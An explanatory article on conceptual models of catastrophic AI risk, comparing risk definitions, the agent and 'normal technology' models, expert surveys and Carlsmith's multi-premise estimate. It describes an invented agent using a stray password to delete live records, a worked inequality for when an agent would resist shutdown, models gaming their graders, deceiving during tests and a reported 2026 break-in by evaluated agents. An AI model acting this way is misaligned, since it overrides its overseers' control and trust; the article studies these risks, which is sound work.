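# Conceptual models used to reason about catastrophic risk from advanced AI

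## What a conceptual model of risk is

A conceptual model of risk is a simplified account of how harm comes about, covering the parts of a situation and how one thing leads to another. Engineers, security specialists, lawyers and philosophers have all used such models to consider whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, and many of their disagreements start with differences between the models. They also disagree about how severe harm must be to count as a catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) defines catastrophic risk as the risk of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. Existential risk is the subset of catastrophic risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential.

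A conceptual model of risk influences which causes a person emphasizes when explaining an event. In an invented example, a software company is testing an AI agent, a program built on a language model that can run commands as well as write text, by having it tidy a test copy of a customer database. The agent finds a password in a configuration file, uses it to log in to the real database and deletes forty thousand records. The engineer who trained the agent blames the training, which rewarded finished tasks but did not penalize actions outside the task. The security officer blames the password, which anyone on the test machine could read. A regulator blames the company's decision to run the test before anyone had assessed it, while managers were rushing towards a release. All three have read the same logs, and their explanations are all accurate.

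### Models, frames and theories of accidents

Most people keep their conceptual model in their head, as a mental model, and never write it down. Two people can argue for a long time without noticing that their mental models differ. Boine (2026), in *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, thinks this happens constantly in AI policy, partly because the label "AI" covers both a statistical classifier that screens job applications and a chatbot that simulates intimacy. Someone picturing the classifier expects discrimination, while someone picturing a future machine with human-level abilities expects loss of control.

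A frame is a way of presenting an issue. The communication scholar Robert Entman, quoted in Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)*, described framing as selecting certain parts of a situation and making them prominent to promote a particular definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. A person can hold one model and choose among several frames. The security officer might describe the deletion to the board as the work of a rogue AI and to the insurers as a lapse in password handling, while believing the same account of what happened.

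Investigators also need an accident model, a general theory of how accidents happen, to guide where they look. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) contrasts older methods, which trace a chain of events back to a "root cause", with a systems view, in which feedback loops, competitive pressure and a weak safety culture all contribute and no single factor is the root cause. An investigator using the older methods might stop at the password, while one taking the systems view would also include the hurried release in the findings, even though nobody can trace a direct chain of events from it to the deleted records.

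A threat model describes who or what could cause a given harm, by what route and against which defences. The term comes from computer security, where the source of harm is normally an attacker. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, distinguishes safety work, which protects the surroundings from the system, from security work, which protects the system from its surroundings. Threat modelling therefore suits an intruder who steals a password better than an AI agent that the company itself deployed. Writers on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, use the term more loosely. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), their "threat model" appears to correspond to what safety standards call a hazardous event, with the AI system as the source of the danger. Chin prefers to keep the terms separate, because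 a threat model implies a threat actor and some AI risks have no clear one.

A risk model is a structured account that links a source of risk to a harm through intermediate steps. In finance it is usually mathematical, with probability distributions. In AI policy it may contain no numbers. Chin cites the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, in which risk modelling means specifying the pathways by which a risk might materialise. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, recommend first mapping the paths from hazard to harm and then estimating how likely and how severe each one is. They find that the code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and that experts have not agreed on what the state of the art is. Their account draws on five traditions (safety engineering, the study of AI catastrophe, the quantification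 of cybersecurity risk, Bayesian causal inference and work on intolerable thresholds), none of which they consider sufficient alone.

### Several meanings of "risk"

The word "risk" causes trouble of its own. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes four senses, which can overlap, and gives an AI example of each:

- An unwanted event that may occur. Someone who calls power-seeking AI systems a major existential risk is using the word this way.
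- The cause of such an event, as when insufficient testing of generative models is "a significant risk".
- The probability of the event: a risk of about 5% that a language model will answer a query incorrectly.
- The statistical expectation, which is probability multiplied by consequence. If a model gives wrong medical advice in 1% of consultations and the average liability claim is $500,000, the risk is $5,000 per consultation.

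So one speaker can call the publication of a model's weights a serious risk, meaning a cause of harm, while another replies that the risk is tiny, meaning the probability of harm, and both may be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) adds a fifth sense from decision theory, where a decision is made "under risk" if the probabilities are known and "under uncertainty" if they are not. Almost none of the probabilities relevant to AI catastrophe are known, so this sense rarely applies to it.

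Laws and standards also define risk differently. According to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026), the EU's AI Act treats risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines risk more broadly, as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which covers both good and bad effects. The objectives are those of an organisation, so a company could follow the ISO definition and still give little weight to a harm that falls entirely on people outside the company.

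### The risk triplet

Another definition keeps probability and consequence apart instead of multiplying them. Kaplan and Garrick, two engineers who worked on nuclear and industrial risk, proposed that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each possible course of events then becomes a triplet, and in Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, the risk is the whole set of them:

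R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Here sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ a measure of the damage. Applied to the invented company, with invented figures and on the assumption that at most one of the scenarios happens in a year, the set might look like this:

| Scenario | Probability per year | Loss | Probability of a loss at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes test data; staff rebuild it | 0.1 | $10,000 | 0.111 |
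| Agent deletes live records; backups restore them | 0.01 | $1 million | 0.011 |
| Agent deletes live records and the backups | 0.001 | $100 million | 0.001 |

The last column is a running total of the probabilities, added from the bottom row up. Plotting it against the losses gives a staircase, which Kaplan and Garrick smooth into a "risk curve". Multiplying each probability by its loss and adding the results gives an expected loss of $111,000 a year, about nine tenths of which comes from the rarest scenario. No scenario in the table costs $111,000. A company that budgeted for that sum would have enough in most years but would be ruined if the rarest scenario occurred.

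Kaplan and Garrick reject the common formula "probability times consequence" in favour of "probability and consequence" because the product makes a rare disaster equal to a frequent nuisance. They also argue that a full statement of risk needs a family of curves rather than a single curve.

Kaplan and Garrick also addressed an objection to the Reactor Safety Study, the American analysis of nuclear accidents published in 1975. Critics had argued that a list of scenarios is always finite and may leave out the dangerous one. Kaplan and Garrick agreed, but they rejected the conclusion that reactors should not be built, because an analysis of any alternative has the same gap. They proposed adding a row to the list for all "other" scenarios, with its own probability. The fact that none of these scenarios has happened yet is always available as evidence about that probability.

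For advanced AI, this row may matter more than all the others, but the evidence for it is weaker. An engineer can learn something about a reactor from years of uneventful operation if its design stays the same. Developers replace AI models within months, so an uneventful year with one model is a poor guide to a more capable successor with wider access.

Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of belief. To give degrees of belief a scale, they imagine a basket of coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence one has of drawing number 632 or lower. This lets people put a number on an event that has never happened, which anyone estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe has to do. But the number describes the forecaster's state of knowledge. When two experts who have read the same studies give 1% and 50%,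 a likely source of the difference is their models of what those studies are evidence for.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

A hazard is a source of danger, whether or not it ever hurts anyone. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, crossing the ocean in a rowboat is a great risk and crossing it in the liner Queen Elizabeth is a small one, though the ocean is the same hazard in both cases. Formally, a hazard is their set of triplets with the probabilities left out. They count awareness as a safeguard, because a driver who knows about a hole in the road around the corner runs less risk from it. They also argue that risk depends on the observer, and give the example of a man in Los Angeles who would have denied that reaching into his mailbox was risky because he didn't know someone had put a rattlesnake in it.

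Disaster researchers use two factors, exposure and vulnerability, to explain how a hazard leads to harm. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* defines exposure as the presence of people, housing and other assets in places the hazard can reach, and vulnerability as whatever makes them more susceptible to its effects. An earthquake in an empty desert involves no exposure, while one under a city of well-braced buildings involves high exposure but low vulnerability.

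Hendrycks and Mazeika apply the scheme to AI as Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability, where the multiplication signs mean only that the terms interact and the formula isn't meant for calculation. A chemical plant can reduce the hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, exposure by building far from towns, and vulnerability by giving its workers protective clothing. They sort AI safety research the same way. Alignment work reduces the hazard, monitoring reduces exposure to it, and robustness work, which helps systems withstand attacks and unusual conditions, reduces vulnerability. In the deleted records case, the agent's readiness to use a stray password is the hazard, the route to the live database is the exposure, and a missing backup would be the vulnerability.

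The equation then divides the whole by "ability to cope". If people lost control of a strong AI system, that ability might fall to zero, and the calculated risk would grow without limit. This follows from the form of the equation and is not evidence that such a loss of control is likely.

How people classify a fact under these terms affects what they do about it. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024) criticises research on existential risk for concentrating on hazards. In the case of AI, researchers treated a superintelligence with the wrong goals as the hazard, so they focused on forecasting when such a system would arrive and proposing technical ways to control it. They paid less attention to weak institutions and fragile infrastructure, which law and policy can address more easily. The paper makes an exception for hazards so large that no preparation would help, such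 as a physics experiment that made this part of space uninhabitable. Whether a hostile superintelligence belongs in that class is disputed. If it does, the paper's advice to strengthen society's defences would be much less useful against it.

The boundaries between the terms are not firm. Chin classes a model's ability to help make biological weapons as the hazard, because the same ability can serve medical research or an attack. The release of a biological agent is then the event, and mass casualties are the consequence. Chin admits that telling hazards from other sources of risk is partly subjective. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* raises a similar doubt about whether a badly specified goal is a hazard in any AI system or only in one that is superintelligent and scheming.

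### Four questions for comparing models

Models as different as a fault diagram and an analogy with nuclear weapons can be compared by asking the same questions about each. Where is the boundary of the system? What counts as a cause? What evidence would change the conclusion? Which interventions follow from the model? For the invented case, the answers might be as follows.

| | Engineer | Security officer | Regulator |
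|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The AI model and its training | The company's network and accounts | The company, its rivals and the rules they work under |
| Cause | Rewards that favoured finishing at any price | A readable password with wide permissions | A test without prior assessment, under deadline pressure |
| Evidence that would change the verdict | A retrained agent does the same thing | An agent without the password finds another way in | Companies that assess their tests have just as many incidents |
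| Intervention | Change the training | Restrict access | Require assessment before testing |

The choice of boundary matters because causes outside it cannot appear in the findings. Jackson and colleagues draw the boundary around the AI system, including its tools and interfaces, rather than around the model alone. This includes the password but excludes the deadline. Khlaaf objects to an even narrower boundary, in which safety means only that a system does what its makers intend. In safety engineering, the analyst must also consider the harm a system does while meeting its specification. For example, if the company's instructions had clearly covered the live records, the agent would have been following them, but the customers would have been no better off.

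The EU's AI Act combines two models of risk. Boine reads the original draft as a response to a run of scandals about biased algorithms in hiring, policing and welfare, which is why it regulates uses in which automated decisions affect people's rights. After ChatGPT appeared, lawmakers added provisions from people who feared catastrophe from ever more capable systems, with extra duties for models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. The strictest rules of both kinds may not cover companion chatbots, which make no hiring or welfare decisions and can run on modest models. Yet Boine cites the suicide of a fourteen-year-old whom a chatbot persona had encouraged. A single case is limited evidence about causes, but it is enough to show a harm that neither model covered.

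A person can use more than one model at a time. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) groups AI experts' beliefs under two headings, AI as a tool and AI as an agent with its own goals, but Crawford, in The Roots of Progress' *Four lenses on AI risks*, uses four models together. As software, AI will have bugs, some of which appear only after release. As a complex system, it may seem stable and then collapse with little warning, as financial markets do. As an agent with interests of its own, it may obey the letter of its instructions or learn merely to avoid getting caught, so Crawford advises giving it no more power than a human would get and at least as much scrutiny. The fourth lens compares AI to a far more advanced culture or species, with the European empires and the rise of humans as precedents.

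These lenses overlap. Crawford treats the fourth as an extreme form of the third, with an agent much stronger than the people it acts for. The third comes with familiar remedies, such as laws, reputation and checks on power, but the essay offers no remedy for the fourth. Crawford suggests that people who disagree about AI could use the list to find exactly where they disagree. Crawford also suspects that how much someone worries about extinction depends mostly on whether the fourth lens seems far-fetched or obvious to them.

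## AI as a tool and AI as an agent with its own goals

Crawford's fourth lens, which compares AI to a more advanced species, rests on a longer argument about agents. An agent is a system that acts to bring about particular outcomes. People who hold the agent model expect advanced AI systems to pursue goals that differ from what their developers or users intend, which is called misalignment. People who hold the tool model expect AI to stay under the control of the people and organisations that use it. The two models lead to opposite advice on some important questions, such as whether many or few people and organisations should have powerful AI.

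### The agent model, step by step

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have studied the technical side of AI extinction risk for two decades. In *The Problem*, an introduction to that risk, they argue that human extinction is the expected outcome if companies build superintelligence with anything like today's methods. By superintelligence they mean AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities. They want governments to halt development.

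The argument begins with the claim that AI will surpass the human level. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and adding computing power to an AI system is much easier than enlarging a human brain. Within a year, AI went from never winning a match of the board game Go against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. AI systems could also help improve their own design, which would speed up later improvements.

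MIRI next claims that very capable systems will pursue goals, meaning only that they will persistently change the world in ways that lead to a specific long-term outcome, whether or not they have anything like human desires. The chess program Stockfish already does this on a chessboard. It keeps playing to win and changes its plan whenever an opponent blocks it. Long real-world projects constantly run into obstacles, so a system that can finish them must be similarly persistent and adaptable. Companies are trying to build such systems because customers will pay for them.

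Training, however, does not fix the goals precisely. Developers adjust a neural network until its outputs score well, but they cannot tell from the finished network why it produces them. MIRI distinguishes two difficulties. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a goal that would be safe for a powerful system to pursue, and inner alignment is the problem of getting any chosen goal into the system at all. MIRI considers inner alignment the more fundamental problem and illustrates it with human evolution. Natural selection favoured only passing on genes, but humans developed a taste for sweet and fatty food, which was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. Similarly, a system might learn to pursue something that merely accompanied high scores in training, and continue to pursue it in situations where it no longer leads to high scores.

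A wrong goal would matter less if the system let people correct it, but the thesis of instrumental convergence gives a reason to expect that the system would not let them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help it achieve other goals. According to the thesis, agents with very different final goals would share instrumental goals such as staying in operation, keeping their present goals and gaining resources.

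An example with invented numbers shows the reasoning. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of reaching its goal if it keeps running, a 10% chance if it accepts a shutdown (because someone else may finish the job) and a 5% chance if it resists and fails. If q is the probability that resistance succeeds, resisting gives the agent better odds when

0.9q + 0.05(1 − q) > 0.1

This is true whenever q is above about 6%. The inequality does not depend on what the goal is, so the thesis covers agents that have little else in common. Ability also matters, because an agent whose resistance would almost certainly fail does better by complying. Its obedience is therefore weak evidence of what a more capable agent with the same goal would do. But the example assumes that the agent pursues only its goal. If training had also led it to pursue obedience, resisting would have a downside that the inequality leaves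 out.

Instrumental convergence does not imply catastrophe by itself. An agent that saves a spare copy of its work on a second server protects its progress without threatening anyone. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* therefore requires the stronger premise of "catastrophic instrumental convergence", that a wide variety of goals imply strategies that would kill all humans if the agent had the opportunity. The usual argument for this premise is that humans use resources the agent could use for something else, and may try to stop it. MIRI adds that most of the goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for people. This shows what would happen if its goals were drawn at random from all possible goals, but training is a very different process, so MIRI's argument depends heavily on the earlier claim that training gives developers little control over goals.

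The final step is that resistance succeeds because the system is more capable than the people trying to stop it. The comparison with a more intelligent species is used to support this step. The arrival of humans on most continents led to the extinction of many large mammals. Humans only had to hunt the animals or want their land, not hate them. On this view, people would be in a similar position once AI systems were much more capable than they are. The comparison leaves out that people design AI systems and can test them beforehand. MIRI responds that the results of tests on weaker systems may not apply to a superintelligence, and that developers could not learn from a mistake that killed everyone.

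### From an off switch to "normal technology"

In the simple form of the tool model, AI is software that people can switch off if it misbehaves. The staff of the invented company in the previous section could have stopped their agent in seconds, but only if they had been watching when it reached the live database. An off switch helps only if people notice a problem in time and are willing to stop a system their work may depend on.

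Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor developed a more detailed version in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight Institute published in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean minor. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They argue that people can and should remain in control of AI, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

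Part of their case is that new technologies spread slowly. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, and then people and organisations gradually change how they work. Factories did not get large productivity gains from electricity until nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign the buildings around production lines. Progress is slower still where errors can cause serious harm. An AI system can learn chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not let them learn by crashing. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), a follow-up to the essay, concludes that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, which gives society many chances to intervene.

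The other part concerns power, which Narayanan and Kapoor define as the ability to change one's environment. They reject the picture of species ranked on a scale of intelligence, with AI about to pass humans. Modern humans are biologically similar to their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is one of these tools, so the right comparison is between an AI system and people who are also using AI. This weakens the second-species argument if people using AI can keep up with AI working alone. In their Knight Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that people cannot keep up in chess, where a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but they predict that few important tasks will be like chess.

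In both models, greater capability could give AI systems more power, which could lead to a loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop them. People who hold the agent model doubt that anyone can keep very capable systems from gaining power, so they concentrate on giving those systems safe goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead prevent systems from gaining that power. Their methods come largely from ordinary engineering and computer security: giving a system only the access its task requires, stopping it automatically when it crosses a set limit, making its actions reversible, and auditing it.

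The models differ most sharply over what testing can show. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI system with the goal of making paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody would give such a system important work. They argue that if a robot was asked to get paperclips quickly and stole them from a shop, it would fail its early trials and its makers would redesign it. MIRI replies that a capable system could behave well during the trials and differently afterwards, much as watching someone play a board game reveals little about how they would use real power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading AI systems have already shown some deceptive behaviour, but regard it as an engineering problem. They say developers can examine the inside of a system and use other AI systems to detect deception. MIRI thinks nobody understands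 the inside of these systems well enough for that.

In their Knight Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. They put it in the same class as the risk from the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was either on course to hit or it was not, and further measurements settled the matter. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that policymakers should fund research and avoid severe restrictions that rest on assumptions many people reject.

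### Resilience and the case against restriction

The essay's main recommendation is resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage when it does. Narayanan and Kapoor sort the policies into four groups:

- General protection for institutions that AI may weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
- Groundwork for later decisions, including research funding, transparency rules for developers and more technical expertise in government.
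- Direct defences that are useful whichever model is right, such as early warning systems, reporting of incidents and protection for whistleblowers.
- Measures to spread AI widely, including competition, open release of models and several regulators rather than one.

Someone who holds the agent model could support everything in this list except the measures to spread AI widely. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that those measures could make a superintelligence harder to control, and they advise governments to pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course. They oppose nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences to build models or bans on releasing them openly. They argue that the knowledge needed to build such models is already widespread, and that if many products relied on a few models, one flaw could affect all of those products.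 A policymaker can't easily compromise between the two positions, because each side's precautions increase the risk that worries the other.

### What the authors changed in 2026

Events in 2026 tested the idea that risks arise mainly in deployment. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents, not yet deployed in the ordinary sense, got access to the internet during an evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) accept that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity.

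Their view of control changed too. In 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* said that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". By September 2026 the authors were writing that control is not a solved problem, and that it will keep pace with capabilities only if companies and governments invest enough in it. They still think that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, and that money spent on control will do more good than money spent on alignment.

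Kapoor and Narayanan also see these incidents as support for their model. The agents were bad at hiding their traces, and their behaviour became public while they were still far from causing serious harm, as one would expect if AI develops gradually and society has time to react. MIRI had already interpreted this kind of evidence differently, arguing that the first systems to attempt deception will be poor at it and that observers will wrongly conclude the behaviour is harmless. Clumsy agents that get caught are consistent with both interpretations, so the incidents alone cannot show which is right.

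The 2025 guide said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, would not lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles lie largely outside the technology. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine learning conference, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. The talk played down the danger but treated such a break as possible.

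*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that gradual effects would not show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies, because the effects may be gradual only at first. It also rejects the idea that AI is a mere tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs. But it suggests that the tool model's policy conclusions may still be right, because defenders need to keep up with attackers. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) criticise the agent model in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. They warn that investigators who focus on a model's behaviour and neglect management's decisions may end up supplying the company's defence. This criticism is about responsibility, and it would hold even if the agents really were pursuing their own goals.

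### A survey of 111 AI experts

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field looked for the two models in the opinions of people who work on AI. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and about 10% responded. The 111 participants rated their familiarity with technical terms and their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. They then read one of four short texts, assigned at random, and rated the statements again. Three texts warned about advanced technology, and the fourth, included for comparison, was an ordinary magazine article about AI misuse.

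Field looked at which answers tended to go together and found two clusters. People who agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own also tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. In the other cluster, people who believed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI also tended to believe that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

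| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% |

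The clusters group beliefs and do not divide the experts into two camps. The percentages for "should be concerned" and "overstated" add up to more than 100, so some respondents must have agreed with both. That is a reasonable position for someone who thinks the danger is real but exaggerated.

Only 21% of participants said they knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Field suggests that unfamiliarity with the research may explain much of the scepticism. But the correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity statistically accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Having participants read short texts was closer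 to an experiment. It made no clear difference to their views, but a few minutes' reading is a weak test.

Nine in ten of the people invited to take the survey did not respond, so those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject. Only 87 reached the final third of the questionnaire. Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, about ten people at most, and most of them came from the fellowship programme that supported Field's research. The percentages are therefore a poor estimate of what AI experts in general believe. The finding that certain beliefs are correlated is somewhat more reliable, but it also needs a larger sample.

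### Eight weeks of argument between forecasters

If the disagreement came from ignorance of the other side's arguments, a long discussion should reduce it. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. A version of the study appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025. The institute recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned participants were specialists, referred by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by members of the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters (generalists with a strong record of predicting world events) and two were specialists.

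Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, discussed it online and by video, and forecast the chance that AI would by 2100 cause an existential catastrophe, which the institute defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, so the medians still differed by a factor of more than 160. Some of this small movement came from outside events rather than persuasion, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

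The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average over the possible answers, narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Such a small reduction is not very surprising, because if the participants had known of a question that was likely to bring them together, they would already have disagreed less.

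Some apparent causes of the dispute turned out to matter little. Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well. The median sceptic put the chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 at 90%, and the median concerned participant put it at 88%. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years at 30%, against 40% for the concerned. The groups differed far more about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

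The Forecasting Research Institute traced much of the remaining gap to differences in worldview. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinctions that followed the arrival of a more intelligent species. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics wanted real-world evidence of dangerous behaviour, so a longer or better version of MIRI's argument would probably not have changed their minds much.

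These findings don't show which group is right. The institute chose people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap can't be used to infer what experts in general believe. The groups also differed in profession and social circle, and a study of 22 people cannot separate the effects of those differences from the effects of reasoning. One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds. The institute thinks this is mainly because people would take a change of mind by peers they trust as a sign of new evidence, but it could also reflect pressure to agree.

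Narayanan and Kapoor give their own explanation for such failures to converge in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They say critics ask them for a detailed scenario of the world in 2035 and treat the lack of one as a weakness. They think such scenarios are meaningful only to someone who already accepts the other worldview. They also warn that mixing the two models may produce contradictions, and that if their own model is wrong, it is probably wrong wholesale.

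### Coherent goals or scattered errors

The agent model implies that dangerous AI systems will fail in a purposeful way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, examined whether current models do. They gave models the same task many times and split the error into bias, the part that recurs on every attempt, and variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next. They define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. In the simplest version:

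incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has an incoherence of 0, while a model that alternates between 6 and 14 has an incoherence of 1, although both are off by 4 on every attempt. The longer the models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures became. The effect of model size varied between experiments, but in several the larger models were more incoherent than the smaller ones. The paper concludes that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

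These results count against a simple version of the agent model, in which greater capability automatically brings greater coherence. They don't refute the agent model as a whole, because the experiments measured consistency rather than goals. An AI system can make the same arithmetic mistake every time without pursuing any goal, and an agent with a fixed goal can try a different route on each attempt. Scattered errors can also do severe damage if a system has wide access.

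The Hugging Face break-in looks more purposeful, since the agents were after information about their grading. Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI from human feedback, regards this general tendency as dangerous. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, Forbes Australia reported. The worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. This differs a little from MIRI's account, in which training produces goals that nobody can predict. A system that seeks high scores has a fairly predictable goal, but instrumental convergence would still apply to it, because controlling the grader is a reliable way to get a high score.

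### What would count against each model

Neither model makes many predictions with dates attached, but they lead to different expectations.

| | Agent model | AI as normal technology |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour in more capable systems | Becomes more purposeful and harder to detect | Continues, but stays manageable if companies invest in control |
| Attempts to correct or stop a system | Capable systems resist when resistance is likely to work | External limits hold whatever the system's goals are |
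| Warning before a catastrophe | Possibly none that developers recognise | Smaller incidents that give society time to adapt |
| Evidence against the model | Very capable systems accept correction even when they could avoid it | Systems defeat controls that a competent company has applied properly |

In the essay on normal technology, Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Their claim that few important tasks resemble chess would be weaker if AI clearly outperformed people at either task, or if companies gave AI systems consequential decisions before the systems had proved reliable in less important work.

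Defenders of each model can also explain away evidence against it. If an AI system behaves well, someone who holds the agent model can say that it is still too weak to resist or is hiding its goals, and ruling that out would take a method for reading goals from inside the network. If AI suddenly becomes much more powerful, someone who holds the tool model can point to Narayanan's qualifier, "unless and until". The agents' escape in the 2026 incidents is compatible with both models because OpenAI had not taken adequate precautions. An escape from a well-secured test would be much harder to reconcile with the tool model.

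## Multiplying the premises of an argument for catastrophe

The argument for catastrophe from misaligned agents has several steps, and it fails if any one of them is false. Some writers therefore estimate the risk by giving each premise a probability and multiplying. If the premises are A₁ to Aₙ, the probability that all of them are true is

P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁, A₂) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ₋₁)

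The bar means "given". Each probability after the first is conditional, meaning it is the chance that a premise is true if all the earlier ones are true. The formula is a theorem, so critics of the method object to the choice of premises or to the numbers people put in.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022), written at Open Philanthropy and first made public in April 2021, is a much-discussed example. It concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could do with power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion.

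| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the premises above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
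| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, and in May 2022 added a note raising the overall estimate to more than 10%. The fourth and fifth figures depend on how society responds to early failures. A trillion dollars in damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, would fall far short of the defeat of humanity. Governments might respond with recalls, laws or bans, much as several countries cut back nuclear power after accidents. They would have less time to respond if AI capabilities were rising very fast.

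The premises' probabilities are multiplied together, so doubling any one of them doubles the answer. Raising the third from 40% to 80% gives 10%, and also doubling the fifth gives 21%. Lowering only the fifth, to 5%, gives 0.6%. Carlsmith got about 1% using low figures for every premise and about 40% using high ones. Carlsmith also admitted that the central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on mood.

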